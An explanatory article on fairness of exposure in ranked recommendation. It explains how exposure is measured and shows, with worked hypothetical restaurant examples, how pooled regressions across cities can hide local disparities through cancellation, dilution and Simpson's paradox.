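# Fairness of exposure in ranked recommendation: why aggregate regression results can hide neighbourhood-level inequities

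## Exposure in a ranked list and how its fairness is measured

Fairness of exposure is a standard for judging ranked lists by how they divide attention among the items on them. A website that recommends restaurants, flats or job candidates usually has far more of them than anyone will read through, so it puts them in order, and most readers look only at the top. A restaurant's position can therefore determine whether new customers ever hear of it. Two papers from 2018 treated readers' attention as a scarce resource that a ranking distributes, and examined what a fair distribution would be.

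Restaurants and homes have fixed locations, so if the restaurants in one part of a city rank low as a group, that area loses customers to others. Auditors look for this pattern by fitting one regression to lists from many cities and checking whether a neighbourhood's wealth or racial make-up predicts the exposure of its businesses. The regression's single coefficient can be near zero even when some neighbourhoods lose a great deal of exposure. The size of a gap, and sometimes its direction, also depends on how the auditor chooses to measure exposure before running any regression.

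### From rank to exposure

Exposure is the attention an item can expect from its position in a ranked list. Outsiders can rarely observe attention directly, so they use a position discount, a function that turns a rank into a number. The usual one is

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+\text{rank})}$$

| Rank | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.12 |

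The curve is steep at the top and almost flat after that. Falling from first to second place lowers exposure by 0.37, while falling from 100th to 300th lowers it by 0.03. The formula also overstates attention at the bottom of the list, since few people scroll to the 300th restaurant but its assigned exposure is still 12% of the first restaurant's. The nine-city audit of Yelp's restaurant ranking uses this discount.

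The formula comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), an older measure of how useful a ranking is to its reader. DCG multiplies each item's relevance by the discount for its rank and adds up the results, so relevant items count for more near the top. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) notes that the base of the logarithm is an empirical choice. There is better evidence for the discount's general shape. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) cites click studies in which the top results received most of the clicks, often regardless of their relevance.

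Group exposure is the mean exposure of the items in a group, such as the restaurants in one kind of neighbourhood. Some researchers prefer to measure each group's share of the top ten, or of the top k items for every k. The top-ten share is simpler, but it gives first and tenth place equal weight.

### Six applicants

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the standard worked example. A website shows employers six applicants for a software job, sorted by relevance, which here is the share of employers who would find the applicant suitable.

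| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| 2 | man | 0.79 | 0.631 |
| 3 | man | 0.78 | 0.500 |
| 4 | woman | 0.77 | 0.431 |
| 5 | woman | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| 6 | woman | 0.75 | 0.356 |

The men's mean exposure is (1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500) / 3, or 0.71. The women's is (0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356) / 3, or 0.39. Dividing the women's mean by the men's gives 0.55, so the women get 45% less exposure, while their mean relevance is 4% lower.

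Singh and Joachims put the shortfall at 30%, but their formula gives about 45%. They may have meant an absolute gap, since 0.71 minus 0.39 is 0.32, and the women's share of all the exposure on the page (35.5%) is 29 points below the men's. Their later calculation supports the 45% figure. It gives the men 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women, and because the relevances are so close together, the women's exposure must be about 45% lower. The correction strengthens their point that sorting by a tiny difference in relevance produces a large difference in opportunity.

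### Three definitions of a fair split

Merit is whatever exposure should be proportional to. In this example it is relevance, and for restaurants it might be quality or ratings. E(A) is the mean exposure of group A, M(A) is its mean merit and C(A) is its mean click rate. Singh and Joachims define three constraints that a ranking might have to meet.

$$\text{Equal exposure:}\quad E(A) = E(B)$$

$$\text{Exposure proportional to merit:}\quad \frac{E(A)}{M(A)} = \frac{E(B)}{M(B)}$$

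$$\text{Clicks proportional to merit:}\quad \frac{C(A)}{M(A)} = \frac{C(B)}{M(B)}$$

They call these demographic parity, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The last two names are unfortunate because they mean something else in American discrimination law. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) uses "exposed utility ratio" and "realized utility ratio" for the corresponding measures.

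An equal-exposure constraint ignores merit. Among the six applicants, it makes the ranking only slightly less useful to employers, lowering DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031. But if the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the constraint would require the same ranking, with roughly every second applicant unsuitable, and DCG would fall by about a fifth.

Under the second constraint, each group's exposure must be proportional to its merit. For the six applicants, this gives a mean exposure of about 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women, instead of 0.71 and 0.39. The constraint cannot always be met. Even with all three men on top, their mean exposure is only 1.82 times the women's, so if the men's merit were three times the women's, no ordering of the six would satisfy it.

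The third constraint needs a model of clicking, and the paper uses a simple one in which the chance of a click is the item's exposure times its relevance. Relevance therefore counts in both C(A) and M(A), and their ratio is the group's average exposure, with more relevant members weighted more heavily. This constraint is thus much closer to equal exposure than its name suggests. Applied to single items instead of groups, it would require every item to have the same exposure, which only a uniformly random order would achieve.

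The choice among the three constraints affects how much a ranking has to change. Singh and Joachims also ranked 25 news articles from two sources. When the articles were sorted by relevance, the second source first appeared at rank 5. This list already almost met the merit constraint. Equal exposure required moving the second source up to first or second place, and the click constraint also required a large correction. Singh and Joachims treat the choice as dependent on the application and do not argue that any one constraint is right.

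### One list or many

A single list generally cannot satisfy these definitions. If two restaurants are equally good, the one ranked second still gets 37% less exposure than the one ranked first. How quickly attention falls with rank depends on people's habits, and it need not match how quickly merit falls.

Singh and Joachims solve this with a lottery, a random ranking policy. They begin with a table of probabilities: the chance that item i appears at rank j. Each row and each column adds up to one. An item's exposure is then an average over its possible ranks,

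$$E(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j$$

where v is the position discount. Both the usefulness of the ranking and all three fairness constraints are linear in these probabilities, so an ordinary linear program finds the most useful policy that is still fair. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann then breaks the table into a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings, and the website draws one of them for each visitor. For the six applicants under equal exposure, a mixture of two rankings is enough.

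Biega and colleagues reached a similar idea independently, by taking turns. Their standard, equity of attention, concerns each item separately. Over a sequence of rankings, the attention an item has accumulated should be proportional to the relevance it has accumulated:

$$\frac{\text{total attention}(i)}{\text{total relevance}(i)} = \frac{\text{total attention}(j)}{\text{total relevance}(j)} \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

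They measure unfairness by scaling both totals to be comparable and adding up the absolute differences for all items. Their algorithm tracks these totals and, at each new request, moves up the items whose attention falls furthest short of their merit, while keeping the quality of the list at or above a set minimum. They tested it on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, with guests' ratings as merit and, in one set-up, all attention going to the first place. When they always sorted by rating, unfairness grew by the same amount with every search. When they let the algorithm reorder the listings freely, unfairness returned to nearly zero about once in every n searches, where n is the number of listings (4,529 for Hong Kong).

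Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) point out in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that measured unfairness over many lists depends on whether one takes the absolute value before or after averaging. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two equally good restaurants, one from each of two groups, ranks first. Each group is ahead by 0.37 in exposure half the time. Averaging the signed gaps and then taking the absolute value gives an unfairness of zero. Taking the absolute value of each list's gap and then averaging gives 0.37, the same as if one restaurant always came first. Singh and colleagues choose the second method because a single query produces a single ranking. The first method suits a restaurant that thousands of diners look up each week. It is much less suitable for an applicant for one particular job, and Ekstrand and colleagues likewise name recruitment as a setting where each list may have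 to be fair in itself. Pooled results over cities are hazardous because opposite gaps can cancel in the same way.

Most ranking systems give each item a score and sort by it. The main result of *Scoring Is Not Enough*, by Singh and colleagues, is a proof that, for their measure of disparity, there are cases where no scoring rule, fixed or random, reaches the best available compromise between usefulness and fairness. This is because an item's usefulness at a given rank depends on that item alone, whereas the gap between groups depends on the other items on the list. In their experiments, reordering the list after scoring got closer to the best compromise.

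### Individuals and groups

If every item gets attention in proportion to its merit, so does every group, but the reverse is not always true. In the six-applicant example, a ranking that satisfies the merit constraint for men and women can still treat the third man much worse than the first, as Singh and Joachims acknowledge. They suggest adding constraints for more groups, in the extreme case for groups of one.

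A group's mean exposure can also be right even when its items are shown unfairly. Ekstrand and colleagues describe two ways this can happen: a system can give a group the exposure it deserves by showing the group's least relevant members, or give an item the right total exposure by showing it for the wrong searches. For example, a vegan café can have a good exposure score because it appears often, even if it appears mainly to people looking for steak. As a remedy, they describe calculating how far each item's exposure in each search departs from what it should have been, and only then averaging over the group.

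Sums over individuals have a similar weakness, which much of the recent work examines. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the sum used in equity of attention with the worst case, which is the largest gap between any item's attention and its merit. They also compare the whole distribution of attention over time instead of only its mean. On data from the doctor-review site RateMDs, reordering to minimise the sum reduced the worst individual gap by 28% but increased the gap between groups by 8%. Reordering to minimise the worst case reduced the worst individual gap by 70% and the gap between groups by 62%.

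They prove, for a certain class of distance measures, that the worst group gap can never exceed the worst individual gap. The group gap can still widen within that limit. On one of their synthetic datasets, the worst-case method improved fairness for individuals but widened the group gap by 36%. They also question the assumption that attention is always welcome. A dentist doesn't benefit from coming first in a search for bad dentists, and a measure that counts this as a benefit can make a ranking look fairer than it is, an effect they call fairwashing.

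### What the number depends on

The 45% in the job example depends on both the list and the discount. Here is the same list under four discounts from this literature.

| Position discount | Men's mean | Women's mean | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log2(1 + rank) | 0.71 | 0.39 | 45% |
| 1/(log2(rank) + 1) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 52% |
| Halves at each rank, zero after rank 5 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 89% |
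| First place takes everything | 0.33 | 0.00 | 100% |

Singh and colleagues use the second. Biega and colleagues tested the third and fourth, the fourth with services such as Uber in mind, which offer the customer a single match. None of these is wrong in general, but a log discount on a long list will tend to understate gaps if people stop reading after the first screen.

The measured disparity also depends on whether one takes the difference or the ratio of the two groups' average exposures. In the job example, the difference is 0.32 and the ratio is 0.55. Suppose a city has 100 restaurants of each of two kinds, and a list shows only ten restaurants, with the first kind in the top eight places and the second kind in the last two. Averaged over all 100 restaurants of each kind, with unlisted restaurants counted as zero, exposure is 0.040 for the first kind and 0.006 for the second. The difference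 is 0.03, about a tenth of the women's disadvantage in the job example, but the ratio is 0.15, which indicates a far more serious disparity.

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked eleven such measures against thirteen properties one might want and found that most satisfied only a few. Several of the failures bear directly on comparisons between cities:

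- The ratio has no upper limit, so one extreme list can dominate an average.
- Ratios from random lists do not average to one. In the coin toss above the ratio is either 1.58 or 0.63, and the mean of those is 1.11, although the coin is fair. Differences do average to zero.
- Values change with the length of the list. Six people with all the women at the bottom gives a shortfall of 45%. A hundred people, half of them women and all the women at the bottom, gives 38%, although both lists are as segregated as they can be.
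- Values change with the groups' shares of the list. With five men and one woman in last place, her shortfall is 40%.

Ekstrand and colleagues similarly conclude that measures of individual exposure can be used to compare systems on the same searches, but not to compare datasets.

Measuring exposure relative to merit also requires choosing a scale for the merit scores. Software often rescales scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For the six applicants, this makes the men's mean merit 0.8 and the women's 0.2. The ranking is unchanged, but the women now get 2.2 times as much exposure per unit of merit as the men, so the measure shows unfairness to men where it previously showed unfairness to women. Star ratings are prone to this problem because they bunch near the top of their range and nobody knows how much more attention a 4.5 deserves than a 4.0.

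Even a perfect ranking does not always score zero. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives an example with four items of merit 1, 0.8, 0 and 0 and a discount that assigns all attention to the first place. The best available ranking gives the second item no exposure, despite its merit of 0.8. Because exposure and merit fall at different rates, several current measures, including the sum from equity of attention, can stay above zero however the items are ranked. A reader who takes zero as the target will mistake this unavoidable remainder for unfairness.

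### Merit and the feedback loop

All the merit-based measures assume that merit is known. In practice a website estimates it from behaviour, mostly clicks, and clicks depend on exposure. Suppose two restaurants would each please half of all diners, and they happen to start in first and second place. After a thousand searches the first has about 500 clicks and the second about 315, because fewer people noticed it. A system that treats clicks as merit will rate the first restaurant 1.58 times as good and keep it on top. Its exposure is also 1.58 times as high, so an auditor who uses the same clicks will find exposure exactly proportional to merit and give the ranking a perfect score, even though the difference in clicks came only from position.

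Singh and Joachims reply that this can be corrected by dividing the clicks at each rank by the exposure there, if it is known. Dividing 315 by 0.63 gives 500, which makes the two restaurants equal again. A click at rank 10 then counts about three and a half times as much as a click at rank 1. This corrects well for position bias but not for prejudice among the people who click. In a footnote, Singh and Joachims concede that the men's small lead in relevance could come from 3% of employers being biased against women.

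The correction also depends on an accurate discount. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) builds on evidence that an item which stands out visually from its neighbours draws more attention than its rank predicts. If a striking photograph doubles the attention a restaurant gets at rank 10, dividing by the standard discount of 0.29 doubles its apparent merit, and the loop starts again, this time from the photograph. The paper proposes shuffling items between lists so that fewer of them stand out, which reduced neither usefulness nor fairness in its tests.

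Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, simulated searchers on three datasets where the true relevance was known, applied the position correction, and compared the inferred merit scores with the truth. The scores put items in roughly the right order on average, became stable with more data and varied little between runs. But their distribution did not match that of the true scores, and their item-by-item correlation with true relevance was only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27. Group averages were much more accurate. On one dataset the ratio of exposure to merit between two groups was 3.42 with true relevance and 3.41 with inferred relevance, and the other two datasets were about as close. When the researchers made the groups unequal in size, the errors grew, and at some proportions the system looked fairer than it was. In this simulation, then, imperfect merit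 scores were a serious problem for measuring fairness to individuals and a fairly small one for measuring fairness to groups. However, the simulated searchers had no prejudices, and one would expect group averages to be less accurate if they did.

A more radical answer is to leave merit out. Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention when one suspects that the scores are biased and cannot confidently correct them. This works immediately for the two restaurants, because their ranking falls short of equal exposure by 37% however many clicks the leader has collected. The drawback is the same as in the example of the applicants with relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.

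The dilemma is hard to avoid for restaurants because a place that few people see will collect few reviews, just as it will get few clicks. An auditor who compares only restaurants with similar review counts may be treating the effect of past rankings as merit, and may therefore find no disparity in a neighbourhood whose restaurants have been ranked too low for years. An auditor who ignores quality altogether may blame the ranking for differences in exposure that reflect differences in food quality.

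## How an average over cities can hide a local disparity: worked examples

After deciding how to measure exposure and what counts as merit, an auditor still has to summarise data on thousands of restaurants in several cities. The usual tool is a regression.

### What a regression coefficient is

A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity from others. The simplest one for this purpose predicts a restaurant's exposure from a binary neighbourhood label D, which is 1 if the auditor classes the restaurant's area as disadvantaged and 0 if not:

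$$\text{exposure}_i = a + b\,D_i + e_i$$

The last term is the prediction error for restaurant i. The software picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Suppose two labelled restaurants have exposures of 0.12 and 0.18, and two others have 0.20 and 0.30. The best single prediction for each pair is its mean, so a is 0.25 and b is 0.15 − 0.25, or −0.10. With one 0/1 variable, b is always the difference between the two group means. A negative b means that restaurants in labelled areas get less exposure on average.

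The software also reports a standard error, which is roughly how far b would move by chance if the auditor drew another sample of similar restaurants. By convention, a coefficient is statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. Readers often take a coefficient near zero with a small standard error as good evidence of no disparity.

If the auditor adds star ratings to the formula, b becomes the gap between restaurants with equal ratings, provided the gap is the same at every rating. A pooled regression similarly assumes that the gap is the same in every city, because it has one b for all of them. City fixed effects give each city its own a, so the regression compares restaurants only with others in the same city, but it still has one b. To estimate a separate gap for each city, the auditor needs a per-city analysis or a regression with extra terms that let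 b vary by city.

The three examples below are hypothetical. In each, exposure among similar restaurants has a standard deviation of 0.07, close to what the standard log discount produces over a list of 300.

### Cancellation

Two cities each have 150 restaurants in labelled areas and 150 elsewhere.

| City | Labelled | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.14 | +0.10 |
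| Both | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

(An average of 0.10 is lower than the exposure of 300th place, so some labelled restaurants in city A must be missing from the list and count as zero.)

The pooled gap is exactly zero, even though the labelled restaurants in city A get half the exposure of the others, because the gap in the other city is equal and opposite. Adding city fixed effects doesn't change this. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.011 to +0.011, which looks like strong evidence that location hardly matters. Data on more restaurants would only narrow the interval around zero.

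This could happen even if no one intended to treat the two cities differently. If a ranking favours restaurants near the centre, labelled areas will lose exposure in a city where poverty is concentrated on the outskirts and gain it in a city where poverty is concentrated downtown.

### Dilution

Gaps cancel out only if they run in opposite directions, but a gap in a single city can also disappear because of how a regression with fixed effects weights the cities.

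Suppose a city has n restaurants and a share p of them carry the label. City fixed effects have the same result as subtracting the city's mean from every variable, so D becomes 1 − p for labelled restaurants and −p for the others. The least-squares slope is the sum of this adjusted label times exposure, divided by the sum of its squares. In one city, the numerator works out as np(1 − p) times the gap, and the denominator as np(1 − p). Adding up over cities c gives

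$$b = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)\,\text{gap}_c}{\sum_c n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)}$$

Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, give this formula for experiments run in separate blocks and trace the general result to Joshua Angrist's 1998 work. The weight is largest where half of the restaurants carry the label. A city where all or none of them do has no weight in the estimate, however large it is. Aronow and Samii (2015), in *Effect estimates are almost always "local." So what?*, describe this as a difference between the nominal sample, which the researcher collected, and the effective sample, which determines the estimate.

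Now take nine cities with 300 restaurants each. (The Yelp audit also has nine cities, but these numbers are invented.) In eight of them there is no gap and half of the restaurants carry the label. In the ninth, a tenth carry it, and their gap is −0.09. The eight cities each have a weight of 300 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 75, and the ninth has 300 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 27. The coefficient is therefore

$$b = \frac{27 \times (-0.09)}{8 \times 75 + 27} = -0.004$$

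The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.003, so it is not significant. In the ninth city alone, the gap is more than six times its standard error of 0.013. If the other restaurants there average 0.16, the labelled ones average 0.07, less than half as much.

The software computes these weights correctly. When variation is equal in every city, np(1 − p) is proportional to how precisely each city's gap can be estimated, and 30 labelled restaurants give a less precise estimate than 150. If all nine cities shared one gap, these weights would give the best estimate of it. But even with different weights, the average would still have hidden the ninth city's gap.

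| How the gaps are averaged | Weight of ninth city | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with city fixed effects | 4.3% | −0.004 |
| Every restaurant, or every city, equally | 11.1% | −0.010 |
| Every labelled restaurant equally | 2.4% | −0.002 |
| Every unlabelled restaurant equally | 18.4% | −0.017 |

The last two rows relate to a result in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2018). The paper proves that the coefficient is a weighted average of two quantities, which under certain conditions are the average effect for labelled units and the average effect for the rest. The larger a group is, the less weight its quantity gets. An auditor who labels most of a city's restaurants may therefore get a coefficient closer to the average effect for the unlabelled minority.

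The same weights can also produce a nonzero estimate when the true average effect is zero. Hazlett and Shinkre simulated seven equally large groups with effects of −9, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 9. In the three groups with negative effects, 10% of the units received the treatment, and in the other four, 50% did. Ordinary regression gave an average estimate of about +2. They attribute this to a misspecified model, which includes only one effect although the data have seven. They also note that some units can get negative weights when a regression includes linear controls. This happens when a linear prediction of treatment from the controls is above 1 for a treated unit or below 0 for an untreated one. The estimate can then lie outside the range that the data support.

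### Reversal

When the controls are flexible enough, as city fixed effects on their own are, the weights are never negative. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) describes the coefficient in this case as a convex combination of the separate effects, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. Without fixed effects, the coefficient is not guaranteed to fall within that range.

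| City | Labelled restaurants | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, averaging 0.20 | 20, averaging 0.25 | −0.05 |
| B | 20, averaging 0.10 | 80, averaging 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Both | 100, averaging 0.18 | 100, averaging 0.17 | +0.01 |

Labelled restaurants get less exposure than unlabelled ones in each city but more overall, because most of them are in city A, where exposure is higher for both groups. City A's higher exposure may just be due to a shorter list of restaurants. The standard discount averages 0.21 over a list of 100 places and 0.14 over a list of 500, so if city B's 200 kilometres of suburbs have more restaurants, the auditor's sample of 100 of them will have a lower mean exposure.

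This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables disappears, reverses or emerges when one divides a population into parts. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described it around 1900, but it is named after Edward Simpson, whose paper on it appeared in 1951. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reproduces his example, in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. Yet treated men do better than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women do better than untreated women (44% against 40%). The overall rates are equal because the treatment group is mostly female and women recover less often.

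A full reversal, where the pooled gap has the opposite sign from every city's gap, can happen only if the share of labelled restaurants differs between cities. City fixed effects prevent this, and in the example they give an estimate of −0.05. They don't prevent reversals between neighbourhoods or types of restaurant within a city.

In *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) found the same reversal in recommendation, with users in place of cities. They compare two measures that other researchers had used interchangeably. One averages each user's exposure gap between two groups of relevant items. The other pools relevant items across users and calculates a single gap. In their small example, one group of items ranks lower for every user but has the better average position overall, 4.3 against 4.7, because it is relevant mostly to frequent users, whom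 the system serves well.

They prove that the combined gap has two parts. Rewritten for cities, their theorem is

$$\text{pooled gap} = \left(\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_0}\right)\sum_c n_c\,p_c(1-p_c)\,\text{gap}_c \;+\; \sum_c (s_{1c}-s_{0c})\,m_c$$

where N₁ and N₀ are the total numbers of labelled and other restaurants, s₁c and s₀c are the shares of each that are in city c, and m is the city's mean exposure. The first sum contains the gaps within cities, with the same weights as before. The second depends only on where the labelled restaurants are. In the reversal example, the first part is −0.032 and the second +0.042, which add up to +0.01.

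Prost and colleagues also studied a recommender in real use. In the combined figures, relevant items from one group got less exposure than relevant items from the other. When the researchers reweighted the data to compare similar users, the first group's relevant items got more. Over 160 simulation runs where the true per-user gap was known, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.9 percentage points on average, while the combined gap differed from the true gap by 4.0.

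Dividing the data can also mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, the average score on an American college admission test rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but fell among students with any given school grade. Schools had started to give higher grades, so each grade band lost its best students to the band above. The overall rise was real, and the falls came from the way the bands were defined. An auditor who splits restaurants by number of reviews risks the same error, because review counts depend partly on past rankings. The auditor can't decide whether to split from the numbers alone, and has to know or assume what causes what.

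### Equal totals with opposite audiences

Opposite gaps can also cancel out between groups of users within one city. Wu, Mitra and colleagues give an example in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022). A job website has two men, two women, two high-paying jobs and two low-paying ones. All four jobs suit all four people, and the site shows one job at a time, so ideally each person would see each job with a probability of 0.25. Suppose instead that the site shows men only the high-paying jobs and women only the low-paying ones.

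| | Exposure of each high-paying job | Exposure of each low-paying job |
|---|---|---|
| To men | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| To women | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| To everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every job has exactly the total exposure it should have, and an employer who checked the totals would have no complaint. The women never see a well-paid job. To detect this, Wu and colleagues define a group-to-group measure:

$$\text{GG-F} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_d|\,|\mathcal{G}_u|}\sum_{D}\sum_{U}\big(p(\epsilon\mid D,U)-p^*(\epsilon\mid D,U)\big)^2$$

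Here D runs over the groups of items and U over the groups of users. The first probability is the average exposure of an item in D to a user in U, and the starred one is its target. In the example, each of the four combinations is 0.25 away from its target, so the group-to-group measure is 0.25², or 0.0625. The all-users measure averages over all users before squaring, so the deviations of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel to zero. If the group-to-group measure is zero, the all-users measure must be too, but not the other way round.

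It is less clear how often the distinction matters in practice. When Wu and colleagues scored 15 film recommenders at seven levels of randomness, the two measures ranked the systems similarly, especially when the only user groups were men and women. But films are a milder case than housing. A housing website that showed Black users only Black neighbourhoods and white users only white ones could still give every neighbourhood its fair total, and no regression on those totals would reveal the segregation.

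### The ecological fallacy

The auditor's data often describe areas rather than the people or businesses in them. The ecological fallacy is assuming that a relationship between group-level figures also holds for individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. As *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts, American states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, but individual data showed that foreign-born people were less likely to be literate than people born in the country.

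*What can ecological studies tell us about death?* also summarises Robinson's argument that a great many different individual-level tables have the same totals. Suppose a city has 100 restaurants, 50 of them in labelled areas. The top half of the list could include any number of those 50 restaurants, from none to all. Someone who knows only the totals cannot tell whether the city ranks restaurants in labelled areas low or high, and adding the totals of more cities will not supply the missing information.

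A correlation can also change sign between levels in well-measured data. *Mind the level* cites a correlation of +0.28 between national wealth and suicide rates across countries, whereas studies of neighbourhoods almost always find a negative one. Both results are correct, but one describes countries and the other describes neighbourhoods.

People can misuse a pooled coefficient from restaurant-level data by treating an average over nine cities as a fact about one street. This is much like misusing an ecological correlation, although the coefficient isn't one in Robinson's strict sense. Census variables add a more literal version of the problem. Knowing that 70% of an area's residents are Black doesn't tell us who owns a particular restaurant there or who eats in it, so a gap between areas doesn't establish a gap between Black and white owners.

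*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the opposite error, the belief that associations between individuals are always closer to the causal truth than associations between groups. If a ranking system uses location itself, for example by favouring places close to a landmark, the neighbourhood is the right unit of analysis, and data on each owner would add little.

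Averages taken one level down may also be unrepresentative. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured inequality in recommendation quality with the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality. For one language model recommending films, the index was 0.13 between groups of users and 0.71 between individual users. Part of that difference is expected because individual results are noisier than averages, but it still shows how much variation a comparison of group means leaves out.

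### What splitting the data costs

The obvious response to all this is to analyse each city, or each neighbourhood, separately. That has a price.

The smaller samples make real gaps harder to detect. A gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error for an auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. In the ninth city of the dilution example, which has 30 labelled restaurants, the smallest such gap is 0.038. For a neighbourhood of 15 restaurants compared with the other 285 in its city, it is 0.052, a third of the average exposure on the list. Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines several characteristics. Rampisela and colleagues divided 523 users of a job site by degree, experience and field of study, which produced 36 groups with a median size of seven and a minimum of one.

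More tests also mean more false alarms. If no city has a real gap, nine independent tests at the 5% level still have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result. Testing four neighbourhood variables in each of the nine cities makes 36 tests and raises that chance to 84%. Testing 300 neighbourhoods should produce about 15 significant gaps by chance alone, and these will look convincing on a map.

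Low power also makes the size of significant estimates less trustworthy. With a standard error of 0.013, an estimate has to be at least 0.026 to count as significant. If the true gap is 0.01, every significant estimate will be more than two and a half times the size of the true gap. A newspaper that reports only the worst neighbourhoods will therefore tend to exaggerate how badly off they are.

A significant gap in one city and a non-significant gap in another do not by themselves show that the ranking treats the two cities differently, though per-city analyses are commonly misread this way. Suppose the gaps are −0.030 and −0.020, each with a standard error of 0.0135. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 0.010, with a standard error of 0.019, so the data give no reason to think that the cities differ.

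All these standard errors assume that restaurants are independent observations, but they are not fully independent. Nearby restaurants share customers and streets, and one restaurant can move up a list only if another moves down. The real uncertainty is probably larger, especially for the neighbourhood estimates.

### Estimating many gaps together

An interaction term lets the gap vary without breaking up the data. The auditor multiplies the label by an indicator for each city and adds these products to the regression:

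$$\text{exposure}_i = a_c + b\,D_i + d_c\,D_i + e_i$$

The gap in city c is then b + d_c. One city must serve as the reference, with its d set to zero, so b alone is the gap in that city only. Hazlett and Shinkre warn against misreading b as an overall effect. For a meaningful average, they recommend computing the gap that applies to each unit and averaging over all units, which gives −0.010 in the nine-city example. In their simulation, the extra terms raised standard errors by about 5% but reduced the typical distance from the truth by almost half. They add that this was a favourable setting, with 1,000 observations and a single control variable. With many controls and little data, they think a researcher could reasonably prefer the plain regression and accept its weights.

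The next step is to test whether the gaps differ by more than chance would produce. The standard statistic is

$$Q = \sum_c \frac{(\text{gap}_c - b)^2}{SE_c^2}$$

If all nine cities had the same true gap, Q would average 8 and would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. In the dilution example Q is 43, which is very strong evidence that the gap differs between cities, even though the pooled coefficient is insignificant. In the cancellation example, Q is about 306 against a threshold of 3.8. An auditor who reports a null pooled result without a test like this omits the more informative finding, which is that the cities differ.

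The test can miss smaller disparities. If the ninth city's gap had been −0.03 instead of −0.09, Q would be under 5, well short of the threshold. The city's own test would be significant at 2.2 standard errors, but not after any serious correction for running nine such tests. With 30 labelled restaurants, a disparity of that size is hard to tell from noise by any method. Detecting it reliably would require more restaurants or repeated lists from the same city.

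Multilevel models are a compromise between one gap and nine unrelated ones. They treat each city's true gap as a common centre plus a random deviation, which *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights* (2026) writes as

$$\theta_g = \theta + \delta_g$$

The deviations have a mean of zero and a variance that the model estimates from the data. If that variance is zero, the model reduces to a single common effect. If not, each city's estimate moves part of the way towards the centre, which statisticians call partial pooling:

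$$\text{adjusted gap}_c = \lambda_c\,\text{gap}_c + (1-\lambda_c)\,\theta, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_c^2}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps. In the nine-city example, the gaps have a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With these values, λ for the ninth city is 0.83 and its gap moves from −0.09 to −0.077. If the city had only five labelled restaurants, λ would be 0.47 and the adjusted gap would be −0.048. The method therefore moves the gaps of small places whose extreme results are most likely to be luck closer to the mean, and barely changes the gaps of well-measured places.

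This adjustment can understate the local harm an auditor is looking for. The formula assumes that deviations roughly follow a bell curve, so if eight cities have no gap and one has a large gap, the adjusted figure for that city will be too small. Nine cities are also too few to estimate τ well, so it is sensible to publish the raw gaps next to the adjusted ones.

Corrections for multiple testing limit false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of nine cities would need a p-value below 0.0056. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real gap.) This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms under 5%, but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with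 0.05 × 1/9, the second with 0.05 × 2/9, and so on, then accepts everything up to the last one that passes. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.020 and the rest are above 0.1, one city passes under Bonferroni and four pass under Benjamini–Hochberg. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg rule makes more sense for screening, where somebody will investigate each flagged neighbourhood, while the stricter Bonferroni rule is better suited to a public accusation against a company.

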